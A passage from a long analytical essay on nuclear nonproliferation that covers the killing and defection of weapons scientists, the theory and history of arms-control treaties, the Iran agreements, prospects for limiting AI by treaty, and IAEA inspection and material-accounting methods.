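The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* estimates that 11 to 20 Iranian nuclear scientists were killed, while *The Telegraph*, as cited in Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, puts the number at more than 30.

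William Tobey, a former American non-proliferation official, first published his analysis of killings of weapons scientists in 2012. He argues that they can at most delay a weapons programme, because it involves hundreds of important people and any country able to run one can replace a few of them. The attacker also has to know whose skills the programme will need next, and that person may be a technician nobody abroad has heard of. Killings might scare others away from the work, and the attacker can deny them more easily than an air strike. But they also lead to tighter secrecy, make negotiation harder and invite revenge.

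Tobey also warned that a government could use the killings as a reason to hide its scientists' names from the IAEA or stop cooperating with it. Iran responded to Fakhrizadeh's death in a similar way. Within days its parliament passed a law, already under discussion, that ordered enrichment to 20% and reduced inspections. Because of that law, the IAEA lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops the following February.

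Tobey was writing about a handful of deaths, but losing 20 or 30 scientists could do real damage. If the United States had only 50 to 70 experienced designers in the 1980s, Iran may have had few people with comparable skills. Iran had prepared for such losses, though. Avaz reports that every key scientist has at least one deputy, and that Iran has moved survivors into safe houses and replaced those who taught at universities. In *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, former CIA analyst Jim Lamson told Fox News that Iran will fill the posts but will find the experience hard to replace. He thinks fear may make the successors less willing to work on weapons. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns that some scientists might sell their expertise abroad.

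American intelligence reportedly thinks the time Iran would need to build a bomb has hardly changed. David Albright's institute replies that the visible damage to weapons research sites calls for a fuller explanation, according to Newsbeast's *Πόσες πυρηνικές εγκαταστάσεις του Ιράν καταστράφηκαν μέχρι στιγμής*. Both positions may be reasonable, because building a crude device takes less experienced judgement than building a warhead small enough for a missile. The killings of scientists have probably delayed a missile warhead more than a first crude bomb.

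The legal objection is strongest in peacetime, when killing someone in another country violates its sovereignty and is murder under its law. Tobey points out that scientists pose no immediate threat of violence, presumably obey their own country's laws and aren't obviously legitimate targets unless their country is at war. Even in war, civilians are protected unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and the International Committee of the Red Cross doesn't generally count weapons research as direct participation. Defenders of the killings answer that a nuclear scientist may endanger far more people than any soldier. Tobey predicts that a government that fears annihilation will ignore the rules, but he doesn't offer this as a justification.

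A general right to kill people who improve a rival's weapons would make scientists in every country with an army legitimate targets. The evidence against the people targeted is secret and may be wrong, and attacks on them kill others too. The strike that killed Ali Fouladvand, a research head in the organisation Fakhrizadeh founded, killed eight other people.

Scientists may not be free to refuse the work. CISAC's *Hecker & Milani* describes how Iran's government has intimidated and imprisoned its scientists. In August 2025 the government hanged Roozbeh Vadi, who had worked at one of the country's most sensitive nuclear sites, for allegedly helping Israel kill his colleagues.

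### Taiwan and Chang Hsien-yi

After China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, Taiwan wanted the option of building nuclear weapons. In 1967 its defence ministry proposed acquiring the means to make plutonium, but the physicist Wu Ta-you persuaded President Chiang Kai-shek to reject the plan. Some officers later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. Taiwan went ahead more gradually and bought a research reactor from Canada of the kind that had supplied India's plutonium.

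In 1974 the CIA concluded that Taiwan was running its nuclear programme "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could make a device in about five years. Under American pressure, the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised in September 1976 that Taiwan would not reprocess reactor fuel. Taiwan broke the promise (Taipei Times, 1999). A Taiwanese official claimed that its laboratory could produce only about 15 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, producing one significant quantity would have taken more than 500 years. But by 1987 Taiwan was secretly building a larger plant.

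A document published by the National Security Archive describes Taiwan's aim as being able to produce a nuclear bomb within a few months, too quickly for Beijing or Washington to stop it. Taiwan apparently hadn't decided to build one.

Chang Hsien-yi, an army colonel, was deputy director of the institute that did the work. The CIA first approached him in about 1969, while he was training in the United States, but he showed no interest. It tried again in 1980, gave him a lie-detector test and made him a regular informant in 1984, according to NDTV's *Chang Hsein Yi Almost Made Taiwan A Nuclear Power*. The Taipei Times (2017) reports that Chang later told a video conference he had feared what ambitious politicians, including military strongmen, might do with a bomb.

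By January 1988 Chang had supplied such specific information that American officials expected Taiwan to identify and prosecute him. The CIA got him a new passport and a work visa through an American company, and he flew to Seattle via Hong Kong. His wife and three children travelled separately. The family then lived in a safe house in Virginia because the CIA feared Taiwanese agents might kill him.

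The United States used Chang's evidence to confront Taiwan and got it to end the programme within a month, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. Taiwan stopped building the plutonium plant and shut down the reactor. American officials and the IAEA then had the weapons facilities dismantled.

According to the BBC, Taiwan was then one or two years from a bomb. That estimate seems short because the plutonium plant was unfinished, but work on the weapon itself may have been further along. Hau Pei-tsun, a former head of the armed forces, told the Taipei Times (2000) that researchers had simulated nuclear explosions on a computer.

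The United States had suspected Taiwan for at least 14 years, and a promise in 1976 had not stopped the work. Chang's defection made further denials much harder. The United States could also insist that the work stop, because Taiwan relied on it for arms and reactor fuel, much as South Korea had relied on American protection. Luck also helped, because Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died within days of Chang's departure, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, was in a weak position to resist.

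### Hussein Kamel

A defector can deprive a programme of skill or reveal its secrets. Taiwan could probably have replaced Chang as an engineer, but the information he revealed ended the programme. Losing one person's skill matters more in a small team, or when that person later works for a rival, as Qian did.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Inspectors had already dismantled the nuclear programme, so his departure didn't slow it. But Iraq's government, afraid of what he might reveal, led the inspectors to a chicken farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents. The government blamed Kamel for hiding them, and admitted to a much larger germ-weapons programme than it had declared and to a rushed attempt in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Much of this came out before Kamel had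 told the inspectors anything.

Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical and biological weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised to pardon him, and gunmen killed him within days. In 2002 American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq could hide weapons from inspectors, but didn't mention that he had said Iraq destroyed those weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles.

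## Treaties that limit weapons technology

Rival governments can also agree to limit a weapon, which saves them the money they would have spent keeping up with each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) gives three reasons for negotiating: to get rid of weapons, to make the military balance more stable, and to gain an advantage. Governments often have more than one of these aims, as the Nixon administration did when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

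Treaties that limit weapons technology are rare. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, can only be part of the reason, because a government could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

### Monitoring that reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring good enough to expose cheating often exposes other secrets too. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman model this trade-off between transparency and security mathematically, with one government that might arm secretly and another that watches it.

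Suppose a government that cheats has a 20% chance of finishing a new weapon within a year. The weapon would be worth 100 to it, and the attempt would use resources worth 4. (All these numbers are invented, and the example leaves out some details of the model.) Before any penalty, cheating is worth 0.2 × 100 − 4 = 16. If the government would lose benefits worth 30 if caught, it will keep the agreement only if the chance of being caught is at least 16 ÷ 30, or about 53%. In the model nobody can hide a finished weapon, so the 20% chance of finishing one provides 20 of those 53 points. Monitoring must provide the other 33 by catching about 42% of unfinished attempts.

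Spies and satellites might catch 25% of violations, which is too few if a treaty needs monitoring that catches at least 42%. Inspectors could catch more, but the more they see, the easier it becomes for their government to win a war. If that government would rather attack than keep the treaty once monitoring catches more than 35%, no level of inspection suits both sides. If it would attack only above 70%, any level from 42% to 70% works. If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was cheating, the two governments could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon.

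Iraq after the 1991 war is Coe and Vaynman's main example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it had deceived inspectors before, so the United States wanted access to everything, including Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons laboratory, and the security service that had concealed the programmes. Saddam slept in the palaces, and the same service guarded him. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed its own people on inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials worried that the next inspection would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected to his security, and Washington took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

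This explains Iraq's behaviour in the 1990s well, but the war less well. Inspectors returned in November 2002, entered a palace within days and found no stockpiles. The United States still invaded the following March. By then American leaders may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

Governments have reached arms agreements when they did not need inspectors or could limit what inspectors saw. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could watch. Talks on armies and aircraft failed, partly because Britain refused inspection. Its military stocks were so low that inspectors would have shown France how little Britain could do to keep a promise of help.

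In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union gave inspectors much narrower access. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues more generally that political change inside a country can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network (2026).

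The trade-off is worse for a country with few weapons, since an enemy that learns where they are might destroy them all. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger expects this to make agreements harder in South Asia and the Middle East.

### Weapons that look like civilian goods

Inspectors also have to distinguish violations from permitted activity. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely armies and industry use them. If the two versions look alike, an agreement needs closer monitoring. If the technology is also widely used, that monitoring reveals far more about a country than whether it is complying.

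| | Military and civilian versions look different | They look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Making nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: some agreements, with little or restricted inspection | Satellites since 1970, drones, computer attacks, biotechnology: almost no agreements |

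Satellites went from being among the easiest technologies to limit by treaty to being among the hardest. In the 1960s they had only a few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 could therefore ban nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, spacecraft could approach and dock with a satellite, and could use the same manoeuvre to repair it or wreck it.

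When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States replied that the shuttle was civilian, but couldn't think of a way to prove it. Close inspection might have helped, but American forces had come to rely on satellites for surveillance and precise strikes, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the necessary disclosures could create an unacceptable risk. Two more rounds of talks in the 1980s also failed.

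Poor Cold War relations for much of this period could also explain the failures. But the first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the two governments signed a missile agreement in June 1979.

It is harder to say why missile talks failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had changed too. In 1964 the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same rockets from the same pads, but by 1970 its missiles were in underground silos. The satellites and the missiles changed in the same few years, so we can't tell from the missile talks which change mattered more. Vaynman and Volpe also knew how the negotiations had ended when they classified the technologies, although they set out rules for classifying them.

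### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under international ownership. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, worked out the idea with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because a plant for making fuel could also be used to make bombs. If an international body ran all such plants, any national plant would break the rules, and inspectors wouldn't have to judge its purpose.

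The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Its main terms were:

- An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, starting with the mines, and would license and inspect the rest.
- Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

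Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. The Security Council veto would stay.

The Soviet Union objected that the plan let the United States keep its bombs while other countries opened themselves to inspection. The authority would probably have a majority friendly to Washington, and it could hold back Soviet industry. Foreign inspectors would also be able to spy throughout the country, and they would have found out how little uranium ore it had at a time when General Groves was trying to buy up the ore everywhere else. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent.

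Some American supporters of the Baruch Plan blamed its failure on Baruch's attack on the Security Council veto, which the Soviet Union was never likely to give up. Others blame Stalin, who had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and had little reason to stop before he had one. Still others doubt that the Americans were sincere. They tested an atomic bomb in the Pacific two weeks after Baruch's speech, and by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in the plan, according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

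Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause, and this seems right. Dropping the clause on the veto would have removed one dispute, but neither government was willing to go first. If the United States had destroyed its bombs first, the Soviet Union could have gone on building one in secret, and opening Soviet territory first would have given the Americans a list of targets while they still had the only bombs.

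### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT of 1968 was much less ambitious. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member can leave with three months' notice.

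The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds its members unevenly. Inspectors monitor the non-nuclear members, but the treaty sets no date for disarmament, and all five nuclear-weapon states still have their arsenals. Many of the other members resent this, though in 1995 the members agreed to make the treaty permanent.

Vaynman and Volpe explain that so many countries accepted inspection because nuclear plants usually stand apart from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets for the Soviet Union. But they also saw that inspection would show the Soviets that West Germany wasn't building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack.

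More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has left. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. That record is less impressive given that countries set on having nuclear weapons could stay out of the treaty, as India, Israel and Pakistan did.

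Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and adjusted for that when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One explanation is that the treaty gives governments better information about their neighbours, so fewer feel they need a bomb in case the neighbours are building one.

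Critics doubt that statistics can settle whether the NPT has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 quantitative studies with varied results and examines whether the effect can be measured at all. One difficulty is that a government may like treaties in general and still want a bomb, or may join the NPT because it has already decided against one. Nearly every country is now a member, so there are few non-members to compare them with, and such a comparison would miss any influence the treaty had on countries that stayed out.

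Fuhrmann and Lupu's result makes it more likely that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained some members, but it can't show how many. South Korea joined in 1975 with a secret nuclear weapons programme under way, and stopped the programme only after American threats.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. Whether a stock of anthrax is legal therefore depends on its purpose, since a laboratory may need some to test a vaccine. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the accused member may have a veto there.

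The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, as cover for a germ-weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no one had the right to inspect the site.

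In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, mostly in private, because they didn't want to damage relations while negotiating other agreements with him. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992. The two governments' caution fits an argument by NIPP (2026), an American defence institute, that Washington is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

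The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, visit chemical companies as well as military sites, under rules that protect trade secrets. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes.

Inspections were only part of the reason for this, since most armies had little use left for poison gas and were willing to give it up. Inspectors also couldn't prevent cheating. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later found that Syria's air force had used sarin in 2017. The investigators could at least establish what had happened and say so publicly, which nobody could do at Sverdlovsk for over a decade.

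Adding inspectors to the Biological Weapons Convention would be difficult. Members spent years negotiating a system of visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the visits would miss cheating and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ weapons. Vaynman and Volpe's scheme predicts both problems for biotechnology, because a weapons plant is hard to distinguish from a vaccine factory and visitors checking for weapons would see much else.

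### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran signed the NPT in 1968, but its enrichment plants had cut its breakout time to two or three months. In July 2015, after years of sanctions, it accepted tighter limits in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union:

| | Before | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,000 | 6,104 | 10 years |
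| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 10,000 | 5,060, all of the oldest model | 10 years |
| Highest level of enrichment | 20% (until early 2014) | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | Yes | None | 15 years |

Iran also filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete and promised not to extract plutonium for 15 years.

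A rough calculation supports the American estimate that breakout would take about a year under these limits. By the standard formula, making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 separative work units. If each of the 5,060 old centrifuges did 0.9 units a year, together they would do about 4,550 a year and need nearly 13 months. Using the permitted stock of enriched uranium would save about a fifth of the work, leaving about ten months, plus the time needed to rearrange the plant.

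Breakout time measures only how fast Iran could have made the material at plants the inspectors knew about. A secret plant could have been quicker, so the agreement also put Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops under surveillance for 20 to 25 years.

Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the veto to make it easier to restore sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

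President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. He argued that the limits expired too soon and that the agreement ignored Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. The first objection had some merit, since the limits on centrifuge numbers would have begun to loosen by 2026. But leaving ended all the limits sooner. A year later, Iran began to exceed them one by one, and by June 2025 its breakout time was down to days.

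Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their right to do so expired. The UN sanctions came back at the end of September. Russia and China called the move invalid, which weakened the sanctions from the start. By then Israel and the United States had bombed the plants that the agreement had limited.

From January 2016 to mid-2019, the agreement kept Iran roughly a year from having enough material for a bomb. Nobody knows whether Iran would have built a bomb in that time without the agreement. Iran had stopped short of building one before 2015 and did so again after the agreement broke down, so the agreement's main effect may have been to prevent a war rather than a bomb.

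### Limits on AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI), which the White House said would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

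After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement that covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese accounts are vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, said Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" without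 saying what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this limits what either country may build. A promise to keep humans involved is a rule about conduct, and Vaynman and Volpe consider such rules more realistic for AI than limits on the technology. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI unless inspectors can examine its inner workings, and they expect armies and companies to use AI for nearly everything, which puts it among the technologies hardest to limit by treaty. The drawback of a rule about conduct is that other governments can respond only after someone has broken it.

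Some researchers want a treaty that limits the technology itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft in November 2025. The treaty would ban using more than a trillion trillion calculations to train a model, about a twentieth of the estimated number used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Anyone with more than about 16 H100-class chips in one place would have to keep them at a monitored site.

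Like the Acheson–Lilienthal scheme, this limit would apply to both military and civilian work, so there would be no need to tell them apart. But it would be far more expensive, because hardly anyone earned money from nuclear energy in 1946, whereas large companies have staked their future on training bigger models. Inspectors would still need access to data centres that hold many commercial and military secrets.

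Other differences make nuclear treaties a doubtful guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies develop most AI, and that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. They add that nuclear weapons stop adding much security once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a government may always want more.

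An article in War on the Rocks similarly objects that some nuclear agreements worked partly because each side accepted that it was vulnerable to the other's weapons. If the winner of an AI race might dominate everyone else permanently, neither side has that reason for restraint. The article still describes Coe and Vaynman's work as useful for thinking about what inspectors could see, but not as evidence that rivals will want a deal.

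That objection holds only if the winner could control what it had built. If both governments believed that superintelligence would probably escape its builder's control, they would see winning the race as no better than losing it, and each would have a reason to stop that doesn't depend on parity. The American and Chinese governments have both said that humans should stay in control of AI, but neither has accepted a limit on its own research.

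## How inspectors check compliance

A government that accepts a limit on its weapons or technology will want to know whether its rivals are complying too. Nuclear inspectors have the most experience checking this. The IAEA has safeguards agreements with more than 180 countries, and people who design checks on other technologies usually start from its methods.

### Tracking declared material

A country that joins the NPT first declares what nuclear material it has, where it keeps it, and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors walk through each plant with the drawings and look for pipes and doors that the drawings leave out.

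From then on the operator keeps accounts, much as a shop does for its stock. It measures whatever enters and leaves, and about once a year it measures everything inside. The difference between what should be there and what is there has a name:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors check the accounts with their own measurements. They count and weigh containers, estimate enrichment with radiation detectors, and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. They can test a random sample of items instead of all of them. If a store holds 100 cylinders and somebody has replaced 10 with dummies, testing 20 at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy.

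Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. One common type of metal seal has random scratches on the inside. The agency photographs them before use and checks them against the photograph when an inspector brings the seal back. Cameras take pictures often enough to catch anyone moving a heavy container. Together, seals and cameras provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the location and amount of declared material. If a camera loses power or a seal breaks, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

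Inspectors visit more often when someone could turn the material into a bomb more quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

Since the 1990s inspectors have also wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect uranium dust, which is very hard to clean up. A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a single particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, so a plant that claims to enrich uranium only to 5% can't easily hide that it has enriched some to 60%. But a sample doesn't show who did the enriching. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. Tests on parts from Pakistan later supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles.

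### How a bomb's worth can vanish in the accounts

Suppose a large plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. (The figures are invented but realistic.) It starts the year with 300 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 in the fuel, ships 7,900 and ends with 390. That leaves 300 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 390 = 10 kilograms unaccounted for, more than the significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

A ten-kilogram shortfall in a plant's plutonium accounts doesn't mean anyone has taken the material. Nobody can measure plutonium dissolved in acid exactly, and some of it sticks to the pipes. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and the typical error is 1% of that, the error is 80 kilograms, so a shortfall of ten is not unusual. If nothing has been taken, the accounts could just as easily show a surplus.

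Inspectors therefore set an alarm level. If they accept one false alarm in 20 years, the level is 1.645 times the typical error, or about 132 kilograms. The table compares this plant with a small one that has the same percentage error:

| | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium handled per year | 100 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Typical error | 1 kg | 80 kg |
| Alarm level | 1.6 kg | 132 kg |
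| Chance that stealing 8 kg sets off the alarm | Nearly 100% | 6% |
| Theft that would set it off 95% of the time | 3.3 kg | 263 kg |

At the large plant, the alarm would go off 5% of the time even with no theft, and stealing one bomb's worth of material would barely raise that chance. A thief would have to take enough for more than 30 bombs before inspectors could reliably detect the theft from the accounts alone.

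Balancing the plutonium accounts every month reduces the typical error to about 7 kilograms, and someone who takes 8 kilograms in a single month has about a one in three chance of setting off the alarm. But a thief can take a little each month instead, and a badly calibrated scale repeats the same error every time. Testing twelve times a year also causes more false alarms. At large plants the agency therefore depends heavily on cameras, seals and its own instruments, which make it hard to carry plutonium out unnoticed.

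Real plants have had large gaps in their plutonium accounts. By 2003, after 25 years, Japan's Tokai plant had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its accounts showed, though officials cut the figure to 59 by recalculating how much had decayed or gone into waste. At Sellafield in England, a broken pipe leaked about 160 kilograms of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed room over several months before staff found it in 2005.

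### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors can account for all the material at declared plants and still miss a plant that the government has kept secret. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year. They checked the reactor fuel and correctly concluded that it was all there. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists on the same site were working on enrichment in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter.

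After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere and to destroy what they found. In June 1991 a team caught up with trucks carrying parts of the magnets Iraq used to enrich uranium, and photographed them while soldiers fired into the air. That September inspectors found documents on bomb design in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for four days because it refused to hand the documents back. The following year inspectors had the main weapons design centre demolished. By early 1994 they had shipped all of Iraq's highly enriched uranium out of the country.

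Laboratory work can also expose a false declaration, as it did in North Korea. In 1992 the country told the IAEA that it had extracted plutonium only once, about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the ratio of the two indicates how long ago the plutonium was extracted. The agency's samples pointed to several separate extractions. It asked to inspect two waste sites that might hold evidence of how much plutonium there was. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

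In 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that some 140 countries now apply. These countries declare their uranium mines, nuclear research and centrifuge manufacturing as well as their nuclear material. Inspectors can visit other locations and take swabs at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They need a reason to pick a place, usually from satellite pictures, trade records or another government's spies, so they can't search the whole country at will. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to February 2021, but never ratified it.

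Wider access doesn't help if governments won't believe the results. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that 218 inspections at 141 Iraqi sites had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. His staff had concluded that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases in Niger were forgeries. They also thought some aluminium tubes that the CIA believed were for centrifuges were probably for rockets. Nine days later the American vice-president, Dick Cheney, said, "I think Mr. ElBaradei frankly is wrong," and pointed out that the agency had missed Iraq's programme before.

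Cheney was right about the 1980s, but the inspectors he dismissed had far more access than their predecessors. After the invasion, American search teams concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

### South Africa

South Africa built six bombs in secret, took them apart and joined the NPT in July 1991. It didn't admit to the bombs until March 1993. Inspectors then had to find out whether it had handed over all the highly enriched uranium it had ever made, since a hidden few percent could be enough for another bomb.

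Inspectors in South Africa went through years of daily operating records from an enrichment plant and calculated what it could have produced. Their first calculations left some uranium-235 unexplained, but after more work on the records they judged South Africa's declaration consistent with the plant's history. The government let them visit any site they asked to see and talk to the people who had run the nuclear programme. They also watched workers fill in two shafts that the country had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests.

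The inspectors' check of South Africa was never exact, and the government had destroyed most of its bomb designs before it told anyone about them. But South Africa wanted to end its isolation and gained from being believed. Unlike Saddam Hussein, its leaders had little reason to fear that inspectors would help someone attack them.

### Iran since June 2025

Until June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily. When Israel attacked, they stopped work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, according to the IAEA (2025). The agency withdrew all its inspectors at the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

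The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, describes two attempts to restart inspections. In September 2025 the agency and Iran signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspectors would return, but Iran cancelled it in November, when the agency's board passed a resolution demanding a full account of Iran's uranium. In June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium with inspectors present. Three weeks later, Trump declared the memorandum over.

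Inspectors still visit the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. They have seen none of the bombed sites, and The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* gives the amounts they can't account for:

- 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%;
- 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium at lower levels.

The first figure is the agency's estimate for the day the attacks began. The agency had counted about 409 kilograms in mid-May, and Iran kept enriching for four more weeks. The agency thinks more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Institute for Science and International Security says some of the stock may also be buried at Fordow, in a tunnel at Natanz or at nearby Pickaxe Mountain.

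Inspectors have never seen the enrichment plant that Iran announced on the eve of the attacks. They had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains uranium, as Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

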